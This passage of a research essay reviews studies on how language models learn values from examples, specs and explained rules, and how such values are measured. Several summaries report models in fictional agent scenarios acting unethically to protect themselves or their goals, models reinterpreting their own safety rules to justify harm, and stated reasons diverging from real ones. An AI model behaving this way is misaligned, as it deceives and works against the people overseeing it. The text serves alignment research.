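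Partington and colleagues tested the size principle quantitatively. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, divided in most versions into two groups. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. The adults saw four ribbon-wearers from one group, were told that each was breaking a rule, and then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from outside that group was breaking it too. A rule for one group covers fewer cases than a rule for everyone, and the difference is greatest when the group is small. If the group makes up 20% of the island, four violations favor the narrower rule by (1/0.2)⁴, or 625 to 1.

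| Group's share of the island | Predicted to apply the rule to outsiders, with equal prior odds | Adults who did |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% |

The adults moved in the predicted direction but were much more willing than predicted to apply the rule to everyone. Seven- and eight-year-olds also responded to the size of the group, while five- and six-year-olds mostly favored a rule for everyone, whatever the group's size. Partington and colleagues conclude that people reason in a Bayesian way from a prior that favors inclusive rules. The direction of the results supports this, but no single prior fits the numbers. Matching the 28% would require starting odds of about 240 to 1 for the inclusive rule, and matching the 48% only about 2 to 1. The adults may have had very different priors from one another, or may have weighed the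 evidence less heavily than Bayes's rule requires.

Learners need some prior of this sort. Partington and colleagues cite an argument by the psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum that if every possible hypothesis had equal prior odds, the best one would cover only the examples already seen, so nobody would generalize.

People also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Stegall and colleagues told 80 adults about mice on a farm with four barns and only two rules. On a scale where 6 meant permissible, the adults rated a visit to the green barn at 1.93 when the rules allowed mice into the red and yellow barns, and at 5.74 when the rules kept mice out of them. Nichols and Gaus (2018), who first reported this pattern in *Unspoken Rules*, explain it by an assumption that teachers choose informative examples. A teacher has little reason to list two permitted barns if mice may go anywhere.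 They also found that people were less inclined to assume an unmentioned act was allowed when it might cause harm.

A human baseline might not give a single target, though. When Stegall and colleagues instead said that mice must visit two of the barns, adults mostly thought that visiting the green barn was not forbidden, while children aged four to six, given essentially the same rules, mostly thought it was forbidden.

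### Narrow norms, combinations and purposes

For the hospital committee, the size principle favors the narrower norm over the principle of autonomy. Suppose that half of the refusals someone committed to autonomy would respect are both clear and current. Twenty clear and current refusals would then favor the narrower norm by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. This assumes the twenty cases are a random sample of the refusals the committee would respect. If no patient with a vague card ever came to the hospital, the record favors neither explanation. A designer who wants examples to convey autonomy as a whole therefore has to include very different kinds of refusals.

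The sampling assumption matters just as much in the Deep Value Benchmark. The size principle does not strictly apply there, because the user could choose only from the pairs on offer, and those pairs never separated harm avoidance from formality. A user who cared only about avoiding harm would have made the same choices. If the chosen options were instead a random sample of everything the user would accept, the size principle would favor the hypothesis that the user insists on both features. Suppose half of all options avoid harm, half are formal, and a quarter are both. Five examples would then favor the combination over either feature alone by 32 to 1, and neither option in the test question has both features. Even without random sampling, a model might suspect that whoever picked the pairs kept the features together for a reason, as the adults did with the list of barns.

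*Learning social rules* objects to this way of thinking about morality. The narrowest reading makes sense for arbitrary rules, but someone who understands a rule also asks what it is for. A law that lets only men vote seems to serve no purpose specific to men, so someone who asks what it is for has a reason to extend it to women. May similarly thinks that statistical learning leaves out much of how adults change their minds. Many Americans, for example, came to accept gay people in general after noticing that they already accepted a gay friend or relative.

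This is the best argument for expecting a learner to go beyond the style of a user's choices, since avoiding harm is easier to understand as a purpose than being formal. But people don't always need a purpose. In the experiments in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, participants settled on a dominant response within 30 trials of feedback, although the moral rules behind the feedback were arbitrary. Examples can also leave the purpose as uncertain as the rule. The committee that respected twenty refusals may have wanted to protect patients' control over their bodies or to protect the hospital from lawsuits, and its members could say which if asked.

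## What models learn from examples, rules and explained values

A committee can clear up an ambiguous record of choices by giving its reasons. Several research teams have tested whether reasons also clarify choices for language models. They changed what a model read about a set of choices, then checked what it did in situations those choices didn't cover.

### One set of cheeses, two explanations

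Developers usually train a model in two main stages. The model first learns to predict a large body of text, then learns from example conversations how an assistant should respond. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage in between. They trained the model on varied, generated texts discussing a model spec, a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave and why.

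In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they value affordable things, value American things, or just like those cheeses. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by attachment to America. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, each on texts about a different spec, then trained both on the same cheese conversations.

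The first copy came to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations cannot explain this difference, because both values predicted them equally well, so the documents must have changed the prior odds. The cheese conversations still contributed, although they contained nothing about art or politics. Models trained on the documents without those conversations generalized the value less well.

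*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that learned to name the owl as their favorite animal. If earlier training had linked this preference to a second behavior, the second behavior appeared too, even though nobody had trained it directly. Without the earlier link, only the preference for owls appeared. The linking stage alone produced almost none of either behavior.

The cheese result shows that a written explanation can determine which value a model learns from ambiguous examples. It doesn't show that reasons are a better unit of measurement than principles, because "prefer affordable things" is about as broad as many principles. A principlist could cite the experiment as support, since the models generalized beyond cheese only after someone supplied a general value to connect the examples.

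### Bare rules, explained rules and subrules

Li and colleagues also used their method to compare ways of writing a spec. Some developers prefer clear rules, while others prefer to explain the values behind the rules, hoping that a model will then act well where no rule applies. Li and colleagues see some of this disagreement in how OpenAI's published spec differs from Anthropic's constitution, and they complain that developers have mostly settled it by philosophical argument.

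They tested for misconduct by making a model an agent in a fictional company, where it had an opportunity to do something plainly unethical to protect itself or its goals. The training conversations had only one question and one answer, so the model had to generalize. With a spec written for such situations, training on both documents and conversations cut the misconduct rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B, two open models from Alibaba. Training on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, cut it only to 48% and 14%.

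To compare specs, Li and colleagues wrote three versions with the same five rules. The first only stated the rules. The second also explained the values and motives behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. All the models trained on the same amount of text.

Both additions lowered the misconduct rate compared with bare rules. Li and colleagues then read the models' reasoning and found that training on bare rules had introduced a new problem, which they call policy misuse. A model would reinterpret its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. Explanations did more than subrules to prevent this:

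| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

A model that misuses a policy acts like the doctor who follows the wording of a hospital's rule but defeats its purpose. A model that has learned what a rule is for can recognize that such a reading is wrong, even if no subrule mentions it. Gert's rules depend on their purpose in much the same way. Subrules work more like specification, in that they settle more cases in advance but leave the model with only their wording in the rest.

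The added text explained why the rules should be followed as well as why they exist, so the models may have become more willing to comply rather than better at interpretation. The experiment can't separate these effects. The advantage over subrules was large on only one of the two models, partly because the other, Qwen3, seldom misused its rules to begin with.

None of the three specs consisted of bare principles, which is the more important limit for the question of units. Li and colleagues compared rules with explained rules, so their result doesn't show how principles such as "respect autonomy" or "avoid harm" would have performed. But it suggests that a short statement of a norm, whether a rule or a principle, leaves a good deal for the model to fill in.

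Two details affect how far the misconduct results extend. First, a member of the team explained in a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* that the misconduct tests, unlike the cheese experiment, used models that had already learned to act as assistants, because the team wanted to know whether the method would help finished products. Second, when Li and colleagues increased the number of training conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, Qwen3 models trained on conversations with written reasoning eventually did about as well without the documents as with them, with misconduct near zero. Explanations may therefore matter most when examples are scarce.

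### Examples with and without ethical reasoning

A developer can also put the explanation in the examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three misconduct tests.

They first generated thousands of scenarios much like the tests, let a model respond, and kept about 10,000 responses in which it did nothing wrong. Training on these responses lowered the misconduct rate only to 15%, a small improvement given how closely the scenarios resembled the tests.

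Kutasov and colleagues then collected new responses to such scenarios, with an added instruction to consider matters such as honesty, established rules and human oversight. They again kept only the responses in which the model behaved well, and removed the instruction before training. The model behaved as well as before but spent more of each response discussing its ethical obligations. This discussion was in the visible response, because Kutasov and colleagues had switched off the model's separate thinking mode. Training on the best of these sets cut the misconduct rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every set contained 8,000 examples, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

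This fits Horty's model of precedent, in which a verdict with a stated reason settles more later cases than the verdict alone. But the two sets of examples differed in more than whether they gave reasons. The best instruction described an agent that deeply opposes deception, keeps to established rules and leaves the final decision to people. Responses written under it probably expressed firmer commitments as well as more reasoning. A cleaner test would take one set of responses and delete the reasons from half of them.

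Another of their datasets is better evidence that models can learn something broader than a particular act. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the model never has to choose whether to act in its own interest. Training on about 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice reduced misconduct to about 1%, as did training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a wider assessment of misbehavior.

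The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The unrevised answers were also thoughtful advice about dilemmas, so ethical discussion alone was not enough. The researchers don't fully understand why their methods work, and they warn that other developers may get different results with other models.

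Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) adapts both methods for Gemini 3 Flash. It reports that example conversations improved behavior on all four of its safety tests, while documents improved it on most. The documents took weeks of failed attempts to get right. Early versions produced models that could list the desired traits when asked about their values but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Asking a model to state its principles could therefore suggest it has learned traits that it doesn't yet reliably show.

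The same team found that sensible examples could teach the wrong lesson. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, they wrote examples in which it did. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". Every example contained an unclear request, so nothing in the data showed that the model should ask only when a request was unclear. In terms of a reason label, the model learned the act without its conditions. The team suspects that this is also why short lists of traits worked badly as a basis for documents. Their most successful trait document explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them, but they didn't test the effect of these explanations separately.

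### How training on one value shifts others

If a model learned values in the groups their names suggest, a designer could predict from the definitions how training on one value would affect another. Liu and colleagues tested this with a table of effects, which they call a generalization matrix. Each of its 49 rows is a value they trained a model on, and each of its 66 columns is a value they tested afterwards.

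To fill in a cell, they first measured how well the original model's actions fitted the tested value v₂, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call this score a. They then trained a copy of the model on another value, v₁, and measured again to get a′. The entry in the cell is:

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a if a′ < a

A positive entry is the fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that training closed. A negative entry is the fraction of the original score that training removed. For example, if a model starts at 0.6 on honesty toward third parties, a rise to 0.8 gives an entry of 0.5 and a fall to 0.3 gives −0.5.

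Liu and colleagues built eight such matrices from four models and two training methods. In one method, the model learned from 4,000 pairs of responses per value, with one response in each pair fitting the value better than the other. In the second, it learned from 5,000 written examples per value. Training on a value raised its score by 0.26 to 0.42 on average, depending on the model and method. It also shifted the scores for other values considerably. For one of the Qwen models, the trained value's score rose by 0.33 on average, while the scores for other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18. The effects were similar across models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.76 between matrices.

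Similarity in activations predicted these shifts much better than similarity in descriptions did, with rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.05. A symmetric measure of similarity could have reached at most about 0.89, because training on honesty may affect tact differently than training on tact affects honesty. The program that compared the descriptions did substantially better when Liu and colleagues instead gave it sample responses for and against each value.

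Activations also predicted how robust a set of values would be better than descriptions did. Liu and colleagues trained 64 copies of a model on six values each, then inserted a reply that violated those values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Copies returned to their values more often when the six values had similar activations (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the descriptions had no reliable effect.

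The matrix suggests that what a model carries over from one choice to another depends more on what the values look like in actual responses than on how someone would define them. A test designer who gives two different choices the same value label, such as "autonomy", therefore can't safely assume that a model which learned the value from one will apply it to the other. What the model learned may carry over less between those two choices than between two choices with different labels.

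However, the comparison of descriptions was crude. For example, one value is acknowledging uncertainty about doubtful information, and another is answering well-established questions without needless hedging. Their descriptions concern the same topic, so a program could easily rate them as similar, yet training on one might well weaken the other. A person who thought about what each value requires might predict far more of these effects than the program did. The low correlation shows that similar wording is a poor guide to these effects, but it doesn't show that the meaning of a value is a poor guide.

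The values were also much narrower than justice or beneficence. Most descriptions were 10 to 25 words long, such as "fixing the specific code issue requested while preserving unrelated working code". These are closer to specified norms than to principles. Liu and colleagues also screened out dispositions to weigh other priorities against one another, because they wanted traits that a single response could clearly show or violate. That weighing often decides the case in Ross's theory and in Beauchamp and Childress's.

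Both the training and the scoring still relied on value labels. A single language model, Qwen3.6-27B, chose the training pairs by judging which response adhered better to a described value, wrote the test scenarios, and scored the answers. If it misapplied a value, a model trained on its choices would still receive a high score for that value. The matrix therefore records how values relate to one another as one model applies their labels. By Qwen's scoring, training on a named value usually increased adherence to that value in new scenarios.

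In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) had people check this kind of labeling. They used a language model to find responses expressing each of 15 values, then trained eight models to favor responses expressing a given value. Human raters looked at 100 of the training responses for each value and chose from four labels or none. The raters saw violence in 99% of the responses labeled "violence" and justice in 79% of those labeled "justice", but empathy in only 38% of those labeled "empathy". Arora and colleagues suggest that people expect some empathy from every assistant and notice it only when a response shows more than usual. The physicians who tagged VALUEPRISM's cases had a similar problem deciding when a principle was affected enough to count.

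Training models on one of these values also made them express others more. Models trained on justice expressed more fairness, and models trained on honesty expressed more transparency. Some of this may hardly count as generalization, since "justice" and "fairness" may describe the same sentences. Other effects are harder to guess from a value's name. Training on any of the 15 values made the models' language more validating toward users, and models trained on creativity refused fewer harmful requests than models trained on deception or violence. The last comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models trained on deception and violence had few examples of those values and seldom expressed them afterwards.

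### Evidence that named values carry over

Defenders of principle labels can cite a study in which models learned from little more than ratings of abstract values. In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) wrote 594 statements expressing 20 values, based largely on Schwartz's theory. One such statement expressed a belief in open and honest communication. They asked three models to rate how strongly each statement motivated them, from 1 to 6. They then trained copies of each model to give low ratings to statements about one value and their usual ratings to the rest.

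The training also lowered ratings of unfamiliar statements about the same value, by about two points on average in each model. Nie and colleagues then gave the models real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o had tagged each post with its central value and the verdicts to expect from someone who cared about that value a lot or a little. If training had lowered a model's rating of loyalty to friends, for example, the model should have become more lenient toward someone who let a friend down.

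The verdicts moved in the expected direction by 11.4 percentage points for Qwen3 8B, 2.9 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.9 for Falcon3 7B. These figures add the fall in one verdict's probability to the rise in the other's, so the actual shift in probability was about half as large. The models had trained only on single-digit answers to survey questions, yet one of them changed its judgments about detailed personal conflicts. In a set of text adventure games, a profile of ratings meant to discourage power-seeking reduced it by about 20% in Qwen3 but made little difference to the other two models.

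The transfer depended on whether the label meant the same thing in the survey statements and the Reddit posts. It worked in all three models for dependability. The survey statements for that value were about keeping promises and being there for friends, and the posts were about people who had or hadn't done so. Transfer failed for interpersonal conformity. Its survey statements were about politeness, such as saying please and thank you, but GPT-4o had applied the label to posts about family boundaries and other complicated relationships. Qwen3's verdicts moved 7.2 points in the wrong direction. A matching label did not guarantee success, since Falcon3 sharply lowered its ratings for personal security and then moved 6.4 points the wrong way on the dilemmas.

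*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about how a response should follow whatever principles a developer supplies when the model is used. On principles left out of the training, these models' responses won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, depending on the model, against those of models that only had the principles in their instructions, and 66.8% to 86.9% against those of models instructed to reflect on the principles. The advantage extended to medical and financial principles. This supports the principlists' view that people, or in this case models, can learn a general skill of reasoning from principles. But a win means only that one response followed a principle better than another, which is easier than finding the right answer when principles conflict.

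### Training on documents that did not last

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much less success than the cheese experiment with a related method, so generating many documents about a value may not be enough to instill it. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 stories, news articles and other documents about fictional AI systems that behave well and why they do so. It trained a second copy on documents about systems that behave badly, and gave a third no such documents. All three then went through the usual training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

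The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions similar to the stories, but the differences were small and tended to fade during the reasoning training. The copies trained on good and bad conduct scored about the same on five of seven tests of conversation, and each scored higher on one of the other two. All three models had similar average scores when acting as agents. The documents included the fictional systems' reasons for acting as they did, so these results are evidence that reading about reasons is not enough.

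OpenAI's result conflicts with Li and colleagues' results less than it first appears to. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone did far less than documents followed by examples of good behavior, and OpenAI deliberately left out such examples to isolate the documents' effect. OpenAI's documents were fiction about AI in general, not explanations of how this particular model should behave, and OpenAI lists knowledge of a model's own spec among the things still to try. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Anthropic's constitution lasted through later training, but that training also rewarded harmless behavior, which mathematics and coding exercises do not.

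In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that linked concern for animals with good outcomes, and another on questions with compassionate answers. On a test of reasoning about animal welfare, the first scored 77% and the second 40%. After training on 5,000 unrelated examples, both scored about 52%. The original gap may have had more to do with quantity than with format, since the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text.

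They also found that models trained on the animal documents showed more compassion for people than models trained on documents about city planning, although the animal documents never mentioned people. The difference persisted after unrelated training. The animal documents were written to avoid ethical arguments and mostly repeated an association between welfare and success, so a value can sometimes generalize to new cases without being explained.

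### Teaching with a unit and measuring with it

Most of these experiments test which materials change a model's behavior, but the best unit for teaching a value isn't necessarily the best one for measuring it. A developer who wants a well-behaved model can reasonably combine principles, rules, stories and explained examples, as Anthropic does, and keep whatever works. A test score, however, is useful only if people can tell what the model did to get it.

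The strongest evidence for explanations came from tests that people can score without deciding which abstract value an option expresses. Kutasov and colleagues counted how often a model committed particular wrongful acts. In the cheese experiment, Li and colleagues checked whether a model preferred the more affordable item. The studies by Arora, Liu and Nie and their colleagues needed value labels for scoring, and their results are hardest to interpret where it is unclear what a label covers, as with empathy and interpersonal conformity.

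Suppose a hospital trains two AI assistants to handle patients' refusals of blood transfusions. One learns only that respecting a refusal is the right choice, and the other also learns why it matters that the patient is competent and the decision is current. Both would respect a conscious patient's refusal, so a test that gave a point for choosing "autonomy" would show no difference. If an unconscious patient carried a vague, ten-year-old card refusing blood, the second assistant would probably recommend the transfusion and lose a point on the same test.

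## How a test could be scored by cases, rules or reasons

A test could tell those two assistants apart if its designers recorded more about each choice than the name of a principle. Suppose a hospital ethics committee lets a conscious, competent adult refuse donor blood, though it knows he will probably die. The designers give a model this decision, perhaps with others like it, and have it predict the committee's decision in a new case. They can use the same decision for training whatever unit they choose, but the unit changes what they record with it and which new case makes a good question.

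| Unit | Recorded with the committee's decision | Test item | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | "Autonomy" over "beneficence" | A frail patient wants to go home alone, and staff fear she will fall | Let her go, the option labeled "autonomy" |
| Specified norm | Respect a refusal of life-saving treatment if it is clear, specific and current and comes from a competent adult who understands the danger | An unconscious patient carries a vague, ten-year-old card refusing blood | Transfuse, because the norm does not protect this refusal |
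| Rule | Do not transfuse a patient who has refused transfusion | A patient who signed a form refusing transfusion asks the surgeon to return her own blood during an operation | Return it if the rule's purpose decides, withhold it if the wording does |
| Case | A second decision, in which the committee approved blood for an unconscious accident victim without documents | An unconscious patient signed a card last month, in front of a doctor, refusing blood even to save her life | Respect the refusal, because this patient is more like the conscious one |
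| Reason | He refused, he understood the danger, and nobody had pressed him | A conscious patient refuses in the same words after his brother threatens him | Transfuse, because the refusal no longer counts in the same way |

The designers decide the target when they attach a principle label. If the model predicts that the committee will keep the frail patient in the hospital, the score can't show whether the model failed to detect that her autonomy was at stake, or detected this and reasonably predicted that the committee would give more weight to the fall.

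Whoever writes the specified norm decides most of the answer key in advance, and other people can check whether a patient meets each condition. A wrong answer is also more informative under this norm. If a model predicts that the committee will honor the old card, it has failed to apply either the requirement that a refusal be current or the requirement that it be specific. The designers can find out which by changing one condition at a time. The norm has five conditions, so one item that meets them all and five that each fail a different one would test every condition separately. Ten more would cover every pair of failures, and all 32 combinations would show whether the conditions interact in the ways Kagan described.

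Designers can't score the rule until they say whether the correct answer depends on its wording or its purpose. If they choose the purpose, a model that expects the surgeon to withhold the patient's own blood has learned only the wording. For the case, people have to set the correct answer by comparing the new patient with the two earlier ones. A wrong answer shows that the model judges similarity differently from those people, but not which difference between the patients it overlooked.

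Only the committee's members can supply the reasons used to score the model's explanations, because only they can say what counted for them. A model that predicts they will respect the threatened patient's refusal has learned that the committee respects refusals, but has not learned the conditions under which it does so. If the designers also ask the model to explain its prediction, it can fail by choosing the right option but giving a reason the committee never had.

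### Programs that learned from scored duties

Researchers looked for something better than bare principle labels long before there were large language models. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe MedEthEx, a program that gives advice when a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment. The health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Forcing the treatment is not an option. An ethicist scores each action on non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's. It learned from four cases:

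| Patient's refusal | Better action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Refuses medicine for minor symptoms because of a false rumor | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
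| Refuses simple surgery for a disfiguring growth, apparently because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

No set of fixed positive weights gives all four verdicts. If w_N, w_B and w_A are the weights of the three duties, the antibiotic case requires 3w_A > 4(w_N + w_B), and the chemotherapy case requires w_N + w_B > w_A. Together these imply 3w_A > 4w_A, which is impossible. Anderson and colleagues therefore used a method that searches for logical conditions instead of weights. It produced the rule that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or prevent a large benefit.

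This is a small example of the problem Kagan raised about adding up reasons. As with his examples, a defender of weights could change the scale. If the ethicist had scored accepting a fully autonomous refusal as 4 instead of 2, weights could have reproduced all four verdicts.

The scoring scheme allows 18 cases, and the learned principle gave the right answer in the 14 that the program had not seen. But the right answers came from the project's own ethicist and the published views of two bioethicists, and no outside raters scored the cases. The evaluation therefore shows that the principle fits one consistent set of judgments.

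The person who enters the scores also makes many of the moral judgments. To give a refusal the top autonomy score, they must decide that the patient understands the situation, that nobody is pressing him, and that pain, medication or irrational fear isn't distorting his judgment. These conditions are nearly the same as those on the reason label for the conscious patient. MedEthEx advises the team to accept that patient's refusal if accepting it scores +2 on autonomy, and to try again if it scores +1. A model given the finished scores would only have to apply a short formula.

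A later program, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), could extend its own list of considerations. It looked for contradictions between cases. If two cases had identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist had to add a feature that distinguished them or score an existing feature on a finer scale. This check would expose the problem with principle labels in the transfusion cases. If an ethicist described both the conscious patient and the owner of the old card only as "autonomy against beneficence" but entered different verdicts, the ethicist would have to say how the cases differed.

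Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles on 28 questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered the same questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. On every question, most of the ethicists gave the same answer as the program.

The result is encouraging but less impressive than it looks, because about 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one of the five ethicists had worked on the project and agreed with it every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. They disagreed most about refused treatment, the subject closest to the transfusion cases. Anderson and Anderson expected agreement to rise if they reworded the questions to emphasize the ethical features. It probably would, but the questions would no longer test whether anyone can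 find those features in an ordinary description of a patient.

### Finding the cases that matter

Bruce McLaren's program SIROCCO, from the same period as MedEthEx, worked on engineering ethics, where professional bodies publish decisions about whether an engineer broke a code of conduct. As Anderson and Anderson describe it, the program predicted which stored principles and past cases were relevant to a new dilemma. It did not give a verdict on the dilemma.

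SIROCCO defined each principle partly by the cases in which people had applied it. In McLaren's comparison, it did better than a version that lacked this information and a program that searched the full text of past cases. This supports the casuists' view that a principle's past applications contain information that its wording leaves out. SIROCCO still used the principles along with the cases, so the result doesn't show that people can do without principles.

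Newer doctoral research, *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, turns published ethics opinions into structured cases. Its retrieval method was better than one based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts so a computer can compare them) at finding the precedents that expert boards had cited. The boards' citations are a useful target because they record which earlier cases people thought relevant when making real decisions.

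The evidence suggests that test designers shouldn't rely on embeddings alone to measure how similar cases are, though embeddings are the obvious way to do it with little effort. In *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write everyday moral dilemmas. To check whether these resembled real ones, they used embeddings to find the three closest dilemmas for each of 30 posts from a Reddit forum. When they judged the matches themselves, they considered only about half similar. They also did not always agree with each other, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.53, where 1 is perfect.

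Two descriptions can share most of their words but differ in the one fact that matters. A program that compares texts would probably rate a case where a mother refuses a blood transfusion for her four-year-old son as similar to one where a man refuses a transfusion for himself, even though the mother is deciding for someone else.

A designer could do better by listing the relevant differences in advance, as Strong's casuistry and Horty's model of precedent both require, and counting cases as alike only when they match on that list. Another better option is to ask people which of two earlier cases a new one more closely resembles, without telling them the verdicts in the earlier cases. Case repositories for AI collect situations together with people's judgments about how a system should respond. They will need one of these methods to apply to situations they don't contain.

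### Rules with worked examples

AI developers already combine rules with cases when they describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a spec with hard rules, defaults that users can change, lists of considerations for gray areas, and short examples. Most examples show one response that follows the spec and one that violates it, often for a request near the boundary of a rule. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good response supplies the plan, and the bad one insists on discussing the ethics of tobacco first.

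OpenAI compares this arrangement to a written constitution with case law. A constitution can't cover every case in advance, so people also need rulings on what it means in particular ones. The tobacco example similarly clarifies a rule about assuming good intentions, which a cautious model could otherwise interpret in several ways.

Paired examples could also help a model learn both a rule's wording and its purpose. The hospital's designers could include one example in which donor blood is withheld from a patient who has refused it, and another in which a patient's own blood is returned at her request. Seeing both would give the model evidence that the purpose matters. The designers would then need a different conflict for the test, such as the doctor who frightens a patient into withdrawing a refusal.

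By OpenAI's standard, a rule is well written if one reader can write an answer to a realistic request that another reader recognizes as clearly inside or outside the rule. Test designers could measure this by having one group write answers and another classify them. "Be honest" is too vague by this standard, and OpenAI calls it a good value but not a complete decision procedure.

OpenAI also acknowledges that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Evaluators therefore still need to test how a model generalizes, even when rules and examples make the intended answer clearer.

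### Grading the reasons a model gives

Some recent tests grade a model's reasoning without requiring a particular verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios. In some, a person asks for advice, and in others an AI system has to act. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for what good reasoning about each scenario should include or avoid. A criterion might require the response to mention someone the decision affects, or to explain a trade-off. Each criterion has a weight between −3 and +3. Scores range from 0, for a response that meets all the negative criteria and none of the positive ones, to 100, for a response that does the opposite.

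A language model decides whether a response meets each criterion. Two experts also made these decisions for a sample of 100 scenarios, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.75, which is unusually good among the tests of values discussed so far. But the experts were only checking responses against criteria that somebody else had written, so the figure doesn't measure whether two experts would write the same criteria.

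A small experiment tested whether the criteria favor one answer. Experts wrote careful arguments of about 500 words for 30 of the scenarios, and other experts argued for the opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not statistically significant. A test can therefore grade reasons without deciding which side is right, something principle labels with a fixed target can't do. The modest averages also show that good reasoning can still miss many of the criteria.

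Across 14 models, the reasoning that models wrote before answering met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. The score for weighing is more relevant here because weighing separates Ross's theory from a list of headings. However, longer reasoning tended to meet more criteria, and the largest model in a family never scored highest before the researchers corrected for length.

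Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores reflect the criteria more than the models. They asked models to write criteria for a scenario, as the experts had done. The lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the experts' criteria, by weight, whereas the same models' ordinary answers scored between 68% and 72%. The models' lists also included many considerations missing from the experts' lists, such as separating facts from assumptions and respect for dignity.

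Zhu and Lazar then had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 check every public criterion against *MoReBench*'s requirement that criteria not be tied to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 proposed new wording for the ones that failed, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. This process changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The experts' wording was clearly stricter than their instructions asked for, so part of the original shortfall had little to do with moral reasoning. But the new wording has a drawback that Zhu and Lazar don't address in their optimistic reading. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, close to the best score of 91.8. Criteria that nearly every model meets are of little use for comparing models. Designers face the same tradeoff when they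 decide how far to specify a norm, because more general wording allows for more good answers but distinguishes them less well.

Zhu and Lazar also point out that nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is good or bad unless people do the same analyses. The essays by *MoReBench*'s experts come close to such a comparison, but they cover only 30 scenarios and, unlike the models' answers, had a length limit.

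### When stated reasons are not the real ones

The reason someone gives for a choice may not be what led to it. A committee member reassured by a patient's calm manner may instead cite the patient's competence because it sounds professional. The same may be true of models. In *MoReBench*, models whose intermediate reasoning scored well did not reliably give high-scoring final answers. The correlation was 0.21, or 0.47 after correcting for length, and neither figure was statistically significant with so few models.

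Training can widen this gap if it rewards a model for using the words associated with a reason. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, to follow utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had already reasoned through 680 dilemmas under each theory and chosen an action. Qwen earned 3 points for choosing the same action as Claude and lost 1 for choosing the other. It also earned up to 2 points for using words from a list associated with the theory.

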